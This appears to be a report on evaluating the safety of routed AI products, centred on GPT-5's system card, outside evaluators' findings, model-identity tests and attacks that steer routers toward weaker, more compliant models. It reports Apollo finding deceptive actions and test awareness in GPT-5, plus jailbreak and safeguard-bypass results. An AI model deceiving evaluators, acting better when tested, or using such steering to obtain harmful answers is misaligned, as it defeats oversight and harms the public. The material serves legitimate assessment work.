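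OpenAI trained gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-thinking-mini to refuse all requests for help with biological weapons and never to give detailed, actionable help on biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses. A fast classifier then checked whether a conversation was about biology, and if so, a separate reasoning model decided whether the user could safely see the answer. OpenAI reused both from ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, and relied on the tests it had run for that launch. It also scanned conversations for signs that someone was trying to create a biological threat, and could ban their account.

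OpenAI says the classifier and monitor ran on all traffic to gpt-5-thinking, including the pro setting, and to gpt-5-thinking-mini. A user who reached a limit on the reasoning model and was switched to its mini version therefore kept the same protection. OpenAI does not mention gpt-5-main or gpt-5-main-mini in this part of the card.

In OpenAI's tests, the classifier recognised 96.0% of biology conversations and the monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous content. If those rates held for the 7.9% of expert prompts on which gpt-5-thinking failed, users would see unsafe answers to roughly 1.5% of all the expert prompts after both layers. The real figure could well be different, because OpenAI had filled the monitor's test with unusually hard examples, and because a jailbreak that works on the model may also work on the monitor. An assessor can't make this estimate for gpt-5-main, because OpenAI gives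 no result for it on the experts' prompts and does not say whether anything checked its answers.

OpenAI may have thought that the fast model didn't need these safeguards. If the reasoning model had only just come close to the threshold, the fast model, which scored about half as well on hard medical conversations, was probably below it. Extending the monitoring system to the busiest model in the product would also have blocked more harmless answers. About a quarter of the conversations that the classifier flagged as biology in its test were about something else, and about a third of what the monitor flagged as dangerous was not.

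This reasoning is plausible, but the card contains little evidence for it. OpenAI discusses no biological capability result for gpt-5-main, and its cyber range results show that a model's general rank can be a poor guide to its ability in one field. The missing evidence matters because OpenAI concluded that, with the safeguards in place, "users cannot cause severe harm" through the routes it had considered. For ChatGPT, that is true only if gpt-5-main either had the safeguards or could not give users enough help to cause severe harm without them. An assessor should ask OpenAI which was the case and request the supporting test results.

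### What the outside evaluators tested

OpenAI names nine outside organisations that tested GPT-5 before release. They include METR and Apollo Research, which study the risks of advanced AI; SecureBio, which works on biological threats; Pattern Labs, a security company now called Irregular; and Microsoft's AI Red Team. Gray Swan and FAR.AI tried to defeat the safeguards. The other two are government bodies, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

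| Evaluator | What it had access to | What it found, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| METR | gpt-5-thinking and some of its reasoning | Catastrophic risk from autonomous action unlikely |
| Apollo Research | gpt-5-thinking, and a "helpful-only" version with refusals removed | Deceptive actions in about 4% of runs, and in 28% for the helpful-only version |
| SecureBio | The same two versions, through the API | Biological capability similar to o3; the normal version refused every long or multi-step task |
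| Pattern Labs | gpt-5-thinking | Solved 17 of 18 easy hacking challenges, 8 of 14 medium and none of 4 hard |
| Microsoft | Several stages of gpt-5-thinking | As safe as o3 or safer in most categories; room to improve with users in distress |
| Gray Swan | gpt-5-thinking | 277 successful jailbreaks in 28,367 attempts to get help with biological weapons |
| FAR.AI | gpt-5-thinking's safeguards, through the API | Partial weaknesses; no complete bypass that kept answer quality high |
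| CAISI | gpt-5-thinking | No separate result |
| UK AISI | gpt-5-thinking and prototype safeguards | Several jailbreaks of the model, one of which got past every layer |

None of these results covers gpt-5-main or ChatGPT with the router choosing the model. Testing only gpt-5-thinking was reasonable for evaluators who had limited time and were looking for dangerous capabilities, which they would expect to find in the strongest model. METR, which had three weeks, estimated that gpt-5-thinking had a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a person about 2 hours 15 minutes. Testing a faster, weaker model would be unlikely to change its conclusion. Microsoft's results are harder to apply to the product. Its team ran almost a million adversarial conversations with gpt-5-thinking across 18 kinds of harm, including sexual content, harassment and emotional dependency. For harms like these,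 the behavior of gpt-5-main, the model that most people use, is what matters.

Companies tend to leave out these limits when they summarise the results. In its main announcement, Microsoft wrote that its team had tested "the GPT-5 reasoning model". On the same day, Microsoft's *GPT-5 in Azure AI Foundry* credited plain "GPT-5" with one of the strongest safety profiles of any OpenAI model. That page also advertises a router that chooses among four GPT-5 models, including GPT-5 chat, and other models on Microsoft's platform. A customer could easily think the praise covers every model the router might select.

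The evaluators did not always specify which model they tested either. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* states that it tested gpt-5-thinking, but its more detailed follow-up, *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, refers only to "GPT-5". METR, by contrast, later said its conclusion was about "models similar to GPT-5-Thinking". In the follow-up, Apollo also adopted a stricter definition of deception in one test environment, which lowered the reported deception rates to 2.46% for GPT-5 and 5.12% for o3. Apollo added that the model's reasoning showed awareness of an alignment test in 14% of runs, so the model might behave better in tests than in use.

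FAR.AI's account differs from OpenAI's in emphasis. In its newsletter *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI wrote that it managed to "fully bypass all real-time safeguards" and that OpenAI fixed the weakness before release. OpenAI's system card described a potential attack that got past the monitoring but made the answers substantially worse. Both accounts could accurately describe the same attack, but someone who read only the card would probably think the safeguards had held up better than FAR.AI thought they had.

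### Tests in the product itself

OpenAI did some testing inside ChatGPT. It divided its work with outside testers into pre-release research, tests of the API's safeguards and tests of the product's safeguards, and it says it also tested the system "end-to-end directly in the final product". But it presents all of this as work on gpt-5-thinking, gives no failure rate for ChatGPT as people used it, and doesn't say whether the testers left the router on. A tester who selected the reasoning model by hand would have used the real product without testing how it chose a model.

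The clearest product-level result is about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model will read, such as a web page or an email. Two outside groups spent two weeks attacking ChatGPT's connectors, which link it to services such as email. They reported 47 findings, and OpenAI considered 10 of them notable. OpenAI made some fixes before release and planned others.

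According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), UK AISI also tested everything from single responses to the complete product, and sent more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. Some of these weaknesses were faults in the product's configuration that let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. Testing gpt-5-thinking on its own could not have revealed them, because they were not in the model. CAISI found serious flaws in a different product, ChatGPT agent, where a chain of attacks could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI fixed those flaws within one business day.

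The GPT-5 system card mentions the router only in its introduction. OpenAI does not report what share of requests went to each model, how often the router chose badly, or any attempt to steer its choices. OpenAI may have tested these things privately, but readers have no evidence either way.

After GPT‑5's release, OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten biological and chemical questions. The rules gave the model in scope as "GPT-5 only", again without saying which GPT‑5 model would answer, although the system card describes biological safeguards for only some of the GPT‑5 models.

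The card has also changed since publication. In April 2026, OpenAI added a section on monitoring the model's reasoning. CyberScoop quoted the card in August 2025 as reporting more than 9,000 hours of outside testing, but the current version gives more than 5,000 and has no note of the change beside the figure. An assessor who relies on a system card should keep a dated copy.

### Outside criticism

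Critics attacked GPT-5's safety within days of its release, but the published criticism was mostly about jailbreaks and contained little about routing. In CyberScoop's *Guess what else GPT-5 is bad at?* (2025), the security company SPLX described the default version as "nearly unusable for enterprises". SPLX ran more than 1,000 attacks and gave GPT-5 2.4% for security and 13.6% for safety, although the scores rose considerably when SPLX added protective instructions. OpenAI answered that it had tested GPT-5 with StrongReject.

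Those scores are hard to reconcile with the jailbreak table, in which even the fast model answered safely at least 93% of the time. SPLX sells security testing, used its own attacks and scoring, and tested without the instructions a business would normally add. In its article, CyberScoop didn't report which GPT-5 model SPLX tested. If it was the fast one, part of the disagreement would be about different models. Neither side gave readers enough information to check this.

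### Should a developer report results by model?

OpenAI had good reasons to report results by model. Readers who know every model's failure rate on the same prompts can calculate the product's rate for any split of requests among the models, including the worst case, in which a user always reaches the least safe model. A single figure for ChatGPT would not allow this, and it would have gone out of date whenever OpenAI changed the router.

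Separate results for each model are also useful outside ChatGPT. Microsoft's customers used a different router with a different pool of models, so they could have learned almost nothing from a failure rate for ChatGPT. Developers can also use results for each model to see which one to fix when a test goes badly.

This approach gives only a range for the product's failure rate, and for GPT-5 the range was wide. A failure rate of 0.5% could lead to a different release decision than one of 6.6%. Model-level results also cannot reveal faults in the parts that connect the models, such as the configuration errors that UK AISI found.

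The method also works only if the developer runs the same tests on every model. OpenAI did this for jailbreaks and some other standard evaluations but not for deception, and it published no results for gpt-5-main on the expert biological prompts. Outside testers worked almost entirely on gpt-5-thinking, although OpenAI later called the fast model ChatGPT's default. For a model with adjustable reasoning, OpenAI has since tested safety at the lowest setting, where most use takes place, and capability at the highest.

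OpenAI could have made the card much more informative by running each set of test prompts through the router and publishing the share that each model received. Those shares would have turned the 0.5% to 6.6% range for illicit requests into a single estimate. The estimate would have needed a date because the router kept changing. OpenAI might have worried that publishing the shares would help attackers, but a share for a whole category of requests would not show them how to word a particular request.

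*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for biological and chemical tests, arguing that the public needs to know what an evaluation tests, how the developer ran it and how the result affected its decisions. SecureBio follows a similar rule, disclosing which configurations of a model it could use for each evaluation and saying publicly if its access was inadequate. Its results table in the GPT-5 card gives the dates of the versions it tested, 13 July for gpt-5-thinking and 26 July for the helpful-only version. If every result in a card came with that much detail, readers could at least tell which part of a routed product each result applied to.

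## Finding out which model answers

OpenAI did not publish routing shares for GPT-5, so an assessor would have to measure them. The assessor would first list every model that a request can reach and record each one's settings and safeguards. Without this list, the assessment would miss any model that did not answer a test request. The assessor would then log which model answered each test request and estimate the routing shares separately for ordinary and harmful requests.

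### Listing the models and what comes with them

An assessor can start with the model picker, but companies don't put every model in it. Three of the fallback models that ChatGPT used in 2026 never appeared there. Help pages and release notes name some of the missing models. The assessor can find others by using the product with a free account and a paid one, from more than one country, and after reaching a usage limit. Outsiders can't cause an outage, so the company has to tell them which model takes over during one.

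Sending many requests will not reveal every model a router can use. For *Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026), Wang, White and colleagues put 800 benchmark questions to six commercial routers in August 2026. Not Diamond's router used five of its 132 models. Microsoft's Azure router used 13 of its 21 models in one setting and 10 in another. The Orca router used 96 of 187, including a few that the researchers could no longer query elsewhere. If a model receives one request in 200, a test with 50 random requests will miss it 78% of the time.

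For each model, the assessor then records the reasoning level, the tools, any hidden instructions that the product adds, and the filters that check requests and answers. For ChatGPT in August 2025, the public record would have given an inventory like this:

| Model | How a request reached it | Biology classifier and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-main | Router, for most questions | Not stated |
| gpt-5-main-mini | Usage limit on gpt-5-main | Not stated |
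| gpt-5-thinking | Router, for harder questions; choice by paying users | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | Usage limit on gpt-5-thinking | Yes |
| gpt-5-thinking-pro | A separate setting | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Choice by paying users, from 12 August | Outside the system card's scope |

The last row would have been missing from an inventory made on launch day, so each entry needs a date.

The inventory also needs to include requests that no model answers. In the study by Wang and colleagues, Azure's content filter rejected three ordinary benchmark questions. A filter like this could block far more harmful prompts, and an assessor who attributed those blocks to one of the models would miscalculate both that model's routing share and its failure rate.

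### What an assessor can do with logs

An assessor with access to the company's logs can send a set of harmful prompts through the product and count how many each model answered. The log should record both the router's choice and the model that wrote the final answer, because a usage limit can override the router. It should also record the reasoning level, the account type and the reason for any switch.

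For ordinary requests, the assessor can take a random sample of real traffic and count how many each model answered. Real harmful requests are harder to find. Companies usually find them with a classifier, which will tend to miss the well-disguised ones, so it makes sense to report each model's share of the flagged traffic alongside its share of a prepared test set.

A cheaper method is possible if the company lets the assessor query the router alone. Wang and colleagues recorded each router's choice and generated the answers separately. This method measures the share of requests the router sends to each model, but misses fallbacks and any escalation after a first answer.

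Some routers change while the assessor is measuring them. Orca's adaptive mode learns from the traffic it receives, and Wang and colleagues sent it 1,000 warm-up questions before the test. A large batch of harmful prompts might therefore alter the shares the assessor is trying to measure. OpenRouter's automatic router bases its choices on which models its users called most often for similar tasks over the previous seven days, so its shares can change within a week even if nobody changes the software.

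### Why asking the model is weak evidence

Outsiders have to rely on what the product shows them. Many developer interfaces return the model's name with each answer, but some products don't identify the model at all. Wang and colleagues left out a router called Sakana Fugu partly because it doesn't show which model it selects.

Evaluators can also ask the model what it is, but the answer may not be specific enough. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, put identity questions to several open models, 500 times each. The models typically gave only their family name and developer, such as Gemma and Google DeepMind. When asked for technical details such as the number of parameters, they gave the right answer less than 5% of the time. This is a serious problem in a routed product, where the strong and weak models often come from the same family.

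A model also tends to repeat the identity given in its instructions. Cai and colleagues told three models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, and all three identified themselves correctly much less often, although one sometimes still answered that Mistral had trained it. Hidden instructions can also make the answer more accurate if the company inserts the right name. That may be how ChatGPT could name the active model when asked, as Turley had promised. But the user is then relying on the company's label rather than the model's own ability to identify itself. And because ChatGPT routed each message separately, the model that answered "which model was that?" may not have been the one that wrote the previous reply.

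### How statistical identity tests work

A more reliable approach is to compare many answers from the product with answers from a trusted copy of the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, sent the same prompts to both and asked whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. Their measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. Let $k(x,y)$ be that count, let $x$ and $x'$ be answers from the trusted copy, and let $y$ and $y'$ be answers from the product, all to the same prompt. The distance between the two sources is

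$$
D = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]
$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average. Suppose two answers from the same source agree at 30 of 50 positions on average, whichever source it is, but an answer from one source agrees with an answer from the other at only 24. Then $D = 30 + 30 - 48 = 12$. If the sources were identical, all three averages would be 30 and $D$ would be zero. Real samples never give exactly zero, so the tester shuffles the answers between the two groups many times and checks how often chance alone produces a distance as large as the real one.

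With 25 prompts and about 10 answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4%, so it detected a typical alteration about three times in four. The alterations included quantisation, which compresses a model to save memory. The test detected nearly every swap between unrelated models, but only about 75% of swaps between Llama 3.1 8B and its larger version. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at less than a dollar per audit, and flagged 11.

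A flag shows that a service's answers differ from the original model's, but it does not prove that the company used another model, because compression, different settings or faulty software could also be responsible. Answers from one flagged service, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B, differed from the original's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo's did.

Newer tests use simpler questions. When asked to pick a random number, a model tends to choose some numbers more often than others, and those numbers differ between models. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used these differences to tell apart 16 models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. They asked five multiple-choice questions 50 times each and compared the answers with 5,000 stored answers from a trusted source. For the four models they studied most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5%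 of the time, and an audit cost less than five cents.

This test's weak point is its sensitivity to settings. When Miao and colleagues made small changes, such as adding a neutral instruction, the test wrongly flagged the genuine Claude Sonnet 5.5 in up to 31% of audits. Larger changes, such as giving the model a persona, made the test flag GPT-6 Sol every time. A chat product adds its own instructions, so comparing ChatGPT with OpenAI's developer interface would probably produce a flag even if the model were the same. A better reference is the same product with the model selected by hand, if the product allows that.

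These tests were designed mainly to check resellers, which sell access to other companies' models and sometimes substitute a different model. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. Some harmfulness scores were well below those of the official service, and others were nearly double. An assessor who tests through a reseller may therefore be measuring the wrong model, and a reseller that passes once may switch models later.

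### Why a mixture of models is harder to identify

A routed product may serve the expected model most of the time and another one occasionally. Cai and colleagues ran the model equality test on a mixture in which 20% of the answers came from a compressed version of the model. The test flagged the mixture about 5% of the time, no more often than it would flag a service that always used the expected model.

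Mixtures of clearly different models are easier to detect. Suppose a substitute model answers a fraction $\epsilon$ of requests, and a test always recognizes its responses and never mistakes the expected model's responses for them. The chance of missing the substitute in $m$ requests is $(1-\epsilon)^m$. To bring that below 5%, the tester needs roughly $3/\epsilon$ requests, or 60 when the substitute answers 5% of them. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, found a similar pattern with IRIS, a test that prompts models for random numbers or strings. For commercial models that it could distinguish well, IRIS typically needed about 64 requests to detect a 5% substitution, 32 for 10%, 16 for 20% and 8 for 40%.

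Those figures come from a measure of how well IRIS ranks honest and altered services. In its stricter form, with 80 requests and a fixed threshold, IRIS caught a 30% substitution 85% of the time and wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time. This result covers only 218 of the 272 pairs of models. The rest were too hard to separate, often because the two models were closely related, as the models in one company's product are likely to be.

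IRIS and the test by Miao and colleagues can also estimate what share of requests the substitute answers. In simulations where the substitute answered half the requests, the estimate from Miao and colleagues' test was typically off by about 6 percentage points with 250 requests and 3 points with 1,000. They suggest using such estimates to check how often a service uses its declared fallback.

However, these tests rely on the share being the same for every prompt, which isn't true in a routed product. "Pick a number" looks like an easy request, so a router may send all of these test questions to the weak model, and the assessor would learn nothing about where harmful requests go. The tests are more useful for detecting a fallback caused by an outage or a usage limit, because the wording of the request doesn't affect that switch.

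To estimate shares on harmful requests, an outsider would have to identify the model from its answers to those requests. Cai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a text classifier was about 98% accurate at separating different models and about 80% accurate for larger and smaller models in the same series. An imperfect classifier can still give a usable share, with the correction that IRIS uses:

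$$
\hat{s} = \frac{f-a}{q-a}
$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of all answers that the classifier attributes to the weak model, $q$ is the fraction of the weak model's answers that it correctly attributes to that model, and $a$ is the fraction of the strong model's answers that it wrongly attributes to the weak one. If $f$ is 62%, $q$ is 80% and $a$ is 20%, the estimated share is (0.62 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20), or 70%. None of these studies tested this method on harmful requests, where it may work less well because short refusals from different models can look alike.

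Identity tests also miss changes in how much a model reasons. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, test for these changes by sending the same puzzle twice, once at a high reasoning setting and once at a low one. If the service treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one, and the high setting would win seven times in a row by luck only 0.8% of the time. Six of the seven resellers they audited failed on at least one model, and some had raised the reasoning level instead of lowering it. A failure is not conclusive, because the method could certify only 20 of 27 models in the first place. A pass doesn't guarantee the exact setting either, because answers from a service that cut "max" to "high" could still beat those at "low".

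Companies could provide stronger evidence. Cai and colleagues found that the probabilities a model assigns to each token reveal much more than its text, but an outsider needs a copy of the model for comparison, and many companies don't release the probabilities. The researchers consider the most robust option to be special hardware that can prove which model it is running. In their test, it reduced output by less than 3% when handling 64 requests at once. However, the company has to install the hardware, and a company willing to do that could share its logs instead.

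### An early measurement of where harmful prompts go

Kassem and colleagues measured routing shares directly by recording which model each router selected. They used 50 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of short, plainly harmful instructions.

| Router | Strong model | Weak model | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation (open) | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 4% (2 of 50) |
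| BERT (open) | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 8% (4 of 50) |
| Llama-based (open) | GPT-4o | Mistral 7B | 48% (24 of 50) |
| Amazon Bedrock, Meta models | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | 69.3% (denominator unclear) |
| Amazon Bedrock, Anthropic models | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Haiku | 10% (5 of 50) |

The 69.3% can't be a share of 50 prompts, because 34 would be 68% and 35 would be 70%. It matches 104 out of 150, and there would be 150 prompts if the researchers had pooled the 50 plain prompts with two jailbroken versions of each. But they describe the Bedrock test as using only the plain prompts.

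A router could plausibly send such prompts to the weak model for two reasons. A router trained on difficulty would rate them as easy because each is one short sentence without maths or code. A router trained on human preferences estimates the strong model's win rate, which will probably be low if that model refuses, because many people dislike refusals.

Kassem and colleagues have some evidence that the training data matters. Of the 48 harmful prompts that one router sent to the weak model, 45 closely resembled training examples that also pointed to the weak model. But later in the paper they write that the training data for harmful prompts mostly favoured the strong model, which is hard to reconcile with this result. The data also can't be the whole explanation, because the three open routers learned from the same preference data and their shares ranged from 4% to 48%.

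The results also depend on the threshold. When the researchers raised it from 0.6 to 0.8 on a separate set of maths questions, the strong model's share fell from 100% to zero. The figures in the table therefore describe particular routers at particular settings, and don't show what ChatGPT or any other current product does with harmful requests. The Bedrock results may be less outdated than the rest, since Wang and colleagues found in 2026 that Amazon's router still offered only older models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3, though Amazon could have retrained the router in the meantime.

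### How current routers choose

The 2026 study by Wang and colleagues is better evidence about current routers, although it included no harmful prompts. The researchers tested 14 settings of the six routers and scored each on whether harder questions went to more capable models. The scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship, and no setting scored above 0.20.

The source of a question predicted the chosen model much better. On a scale from 0 (the source gives no information about which model was chosen) to 1 (the source fully predicts it), 13 of the 14 settings scored between 0.36 and 0.79. Routers often sent most questions from one benchmark to a single model, regardless of difficulty. In five settings, questions that needed longer answers tended to go to cheaper models, even though those questions were generally harder.

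Wang and colleagues argue that the usual way of judging routers, by accuracy for a given cost, encourages this. On the hardest questions both models often fail, so paying for the strong one adds little accuracy. Short answers from an expensive model also cost less than long ones.

If routers treat harmful requests in the same way, a single collection such as AdvBench could give a very misleading share. Its prompts are alike in style, so they might all go to one model, while a request for malicious code or a long laboratory protocol goes to another. An assessor should therefore use harmful prompts from several sources, vary their topic and length, and report the share for each group. Wang and colleagues tested only single messages in English, so their results may not apply to long conversations or other languages.

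### How many prompts a share needs

A share measured on a sample of prompts will differ by chance from the true one. If the true share is $s$ and the assessor uses $n$ independent prompts, the typical size of the error is

$$
\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}
$$

In the invented product from earlier, the strong model fails on 1% of harmful requests and the weak model fails on 8%. This example assumes that the weak model answers 90% of the test prompts. The table gives 95% confidence intervals using Wilson's method, which works better than the simple formula when a share is near 0 or 100%.

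| Harmful prompts | Answered by the weak model | Range for its true share | Resulting failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | 6.5% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | 7.2% to 7.4% |

Using twenty times as many prompts narrows the range by a factor of about four and a half. For this product, 50 prompts might be enough, because the two models' failure rates are only 7 percentage points apart. But if the weak model always complied and the strong one never did, as with the plain prompts in the study by Kassem and colleagues, the product's failure rate would be as uncertain as the share.

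By the same method, the true share could be anywhere from 1% to 13% for the first open router, which scored 4%, and from 3% to 19% for the second, which scored 8%. Kassem and colleagues therefore can't show that these two routers differ. The third router's 48% is compatible with a coin toss, but chance can't explain the gap between it and the first two.

The 1,000 prompts have to be substantially different from one another. Twenty light rewordings of each of 50 prompts would provide much less information than the formula implies, and repeating a prompt word for word would add none if the router always sends the same text to the same model. Splitting the prompts evenly among ten topics leaves 100 for each, so a 90% share within a topic is uncertain by about 6 percentage points either way.

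An outsider who has to infer the model from its answers needs more prompts than someone who can read the logs. With the 80% accurate classifier and the 70% share from the earlier example, the outsider would need about three times as many for the same precision, even if they knew the classifier's error rates exactly.

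## Testing whether users can steer the router

A routing share measured on ordinarily worded requests applies to users who aren't trying to influence the router. A user can try to steer it by adding a sentence or a string of odd characters, which may send the request to a different model. An assessor has to find out how far such a rerouting attack can change the routing share and how it affects the answers.

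### Who would steer, and towards which model

Which model an attacker steers requests toward depends on the attacker's motive. A customer who pays a flat price might send every request to the strong model to get better answers than the price covers, and a saboteur might do the same to run up a company's bill. Someone able to tamper with other people's messages might send them to the weak model to give those people poor answers. A malicious user will want the model most likely to comply, which might be the weak model or an older one. If the task needs expertise that only the strong model has, that user may want the strong model instead.

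The test also has to specify what the attacker knows.

| Attacker's access | Where this is realistic |
|---|---|
| The router's code and internal values | Open-source routers, leaks, insiders |
| The score the router gives to any request | Open-source routers and services that reveal scores |
| A similar router of the attacker's own | Most commercial routers |
| Only the product's replies | ChatGPT and other chat products |

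Researchers don't use the same labels for these levels of access. One team calls an attack "white-box", meaning full knowledge, and another calls the same attack "gray-box" because it needs only the scores. An assessor should describe the access rather than rely on a label.

### Recording the change of model and the change in answers

The usual measure of success is the fraction of requests that the attack moved, counting only those that would otherwise have gone to a different model. On its own this can mislead, because the same added text may push other requests the opposite way. Let $w$ be the weak model's share before the attack, $a$ the fraction of requests bound for the strong model that move to the weak one, and $b$ the fraction that move in the other direction. The weak model's new share is

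$$
w' = w + (1-w)a - wb
$$

If the weak model starts with 50% of requests, and the attack moves 40% of the other requests to it and 10% of its own requests to a stronger model, its new share is 50 + 20 − 5, or 65%. Someone who read only "40% success" might expect 70%.

The assessor should record the change in unsafe answers separately from the change in routing, because the added text also reaches the model that answers and might confuse or jailbreak it. To separate these effects from routing, the assessor can send the altered requests straight to each model. If each model fails as often with the added text as without it, any change in the product's failure rate comes from routing.

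A second control is to add text that wasn't designed to steer the router. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, tried short random strings on four open-source routers. Depending on the router and the type of question, the strings moved 6% to 97% of the weak model's requests to the strong model. An attack that moves 60% of requests may therefore be no more effective than random text.

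### The first demonstrations

Shafran and colleagues presented steering as a security problem separate from jailbreaking. They called the property they wanted to protect *control plane integrity*, borrowing a term from computer networking. The property holds if nothing users write can make the system break the operator's policy, for instance that at most half of all requests should go to the expensive model.

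The researchers tested the four RouteLLM routers introduced earlier: one built on BERT, one that looks up similar past requests, one that scores each model by matrix factorisation, and one built on Llama. They set each router to send about half of its ordinary requests to the strong model. They then used an automated search to find short strings of text that raised the router's score, and put the same string in front of every question.

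When the researchers had access to the router's scores, their attack strings moved between 73% and 100% of the weak model's requests to the strong model, and none the other way. Strings made on one router and used on another still moved about 70% on average, though only 16% in one pairing. The strings did little harm to the answers. Accuracy on school maths problems rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the strong model was now answering nearly all of them. A few answers included a remark about a jumble of characters before addressing the question.

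Telling the router that a question was complex worked badly. On the maths problems, four differently worded instructions of this kind made the matrix factorisation router send every request to the weak model, including those it would otherwise have sent to the strong one. The routers in this study were classifiers that score a text as a whole, so they don't follow instructions. This matters for safety testing because ordinary English can accidentally lower a router's score.

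Shafran and colleagues also tried the strings on commercial routers whose workings they could not see.

| Router, as of late 2024 | Strong model's share before | Effect of the added strings |
|---|---|---|
| Unify | 49% | Moved 79–91% of the weak model's requests up; costs rose 1.7 times |
| NotDiamond | 82% | Moved 15–21% up and 1–3% down |
| OpenRouter | 4% | 9 of 40 strings moved every request to GPT-4o; the others had no effect |

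A fourth router, Martian, appeared to ignore the list of models it was given, so the researchers left it out. The OpenRouter result is a good reason to report each string separately. An attacker who tried all 40 would find one that always worked and keep using it, but an average would suggest the attack worked about a fifth of the time. With the string that always worked, OpenRouter paid more than eight times as much to answer the same questions. These figures are two years old, and OpenRouter now chooses models differently.

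The study measured cost and quality, and left open whether steering could also help someone get harmful answers.

### What happened with harmful requests

Zhang and colleagues tested this a year later. They used the same four routers, with GPT-4o as the strong model and Mixtral 8x7B as the weak one. Their 250 harmful prompts came from 50 questions, each asked once plainly and in four jailbroken forms. They used a classifier to label each answer as harmful or not. For each attack method, they made ten pieces of steering text and averaged the results.

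In the table, each cell gives the weak model's share of the prompts, followed by the share of answers that were unsafe.

| Router | No attack | Attacker sees the scores | Attacker has no access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 50.0%, 42.8% | 96.2%, 73.4% | 81.3%, 63.7% |
| Similar past requests | 50.4%, 45.2% | 72.6%, 58.9% | 53.3%, 46.7% |
| BERT | 50.0%, 45.2% | 61.4%, 52.4% | 54.0%, 47.3% |
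| Llama | 50.0%, 40.4% | 47.8%, 39.5% | 67.0%, 50.8% |

The worst case is the matrix factorisation router, where unsafe answers rose by about 31 percentage points. The models had not changed, and as shown earlier, weighting their separate failure rates (10.4% and 76.0%) by each model's new share of requests predicts almost exactly this result.

The same calculation comes within four points of the measured rate for every router and attack in the study. The BERT router's failure rate was about two points above the prediction before any attack and stayed slightly above it afterwards, while the Llama router's was below the prediction throughout. We would expect this pattern if the routers differed in which prompts they sent to each model and the steering text did little except change which model received the prompt. To confirm this, an assessor would need to generate new answers to the altered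 prompts, since reusing stored answers to the original prompts would produce the same close fit.

The attacks were much weaker than the study's summary suggests. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the average success rate exceeded 80%, but across the nine combinations of router and attack on harmful prompts it was about 33%. The attacker with "no access" also had some help, because the method chooses example questions using stand-in routers, and the researchers used the four routers they were testing as the stand-ins. A real outsider would have to use other routers and might do worse.

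The starting point of 50% is also artificial. Zhang and colleagues set each threshold so that the harmful prompts would split evenly, whereas an operator would tune it on ordinary traffic. An operator who tuned the matrix factorisation router on open-ended questions would already be sending at least half of the harmful prompts to the weak model, as with the BERT router in the earlier example. In tests by Kassem and colleagues, open-source routers sent most plainly harmful prompts to the weak model without any attack. The higher that share is, the less steering can add to it. Reporting only the increase caused by an attack would therefore make a product with a high initial share look better than one that started at 50%, so the report should give the rates before and after the attack.

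Short, readable requests were the easiest to redirect. Long jailbreak templates were harder, and prompts that hide the request inside nested stories could hardly be redirected on two of the routers. An attacker may therefore have to choose between a jailbreak that works well on the model and a request that is easy to steer. The assessor should test steering and jailbreaking together, because multiplying their separate success rates would ignore this conflict.

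### Why pushing requests up was easier

On the Llama router, two of the three attacks lowered the weak model's share of prompts instead of raising it. The attack that used the router's scores moved 8.7% of the strong model's prompts to the weak model, as intended, but the formula above implies that it also moved about 13% of the weak model's prompts to the strong model. The weak model's share therefore fell from 50% to 47.8%. An attack with full knowledge of the router did slightly worse, and unsafe answers fell from 40.4% to 39.0%. Shafran and colleagues had found the same weakness with ordinary questions. When they tried to move these to the weak model on the Llama router, they succeeded with at most 5%, and they moved between 21% and 55% of the weak model's questions to the strong model.

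Zhang and colleagues tested both directions on one set of 100 maths problems. Averaged over the same nine combinations, their attacks moved about 80% of the eligible problems up but only 47% down.

Their explanation is that a router of this kind responds to signs of difficulty, and adding almost anything to a request makes it look more difficult. The search tends to produce rare words and broken fragments, which look harder still. Inside the Llama router, simple questions with upward steering text attached clustered near complex ones. To lower a request's score, the added text has to more than offset the increase caused by its own strangeness. Readable text written by another language model avoided this problem and lowered the scores consistently, though usually by a small amount. On the Llama router it was the only method that worked, raising the weak model's share to 67%.

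The matrix factorisation router doesn't fit this account well. It was among the harder routers to steer towards the stronger model on some questions, but by far the easiest to steer towards the weaker one. An assessor can't assume that a router is safe from steering in one direction because it was hard to steer in the other.

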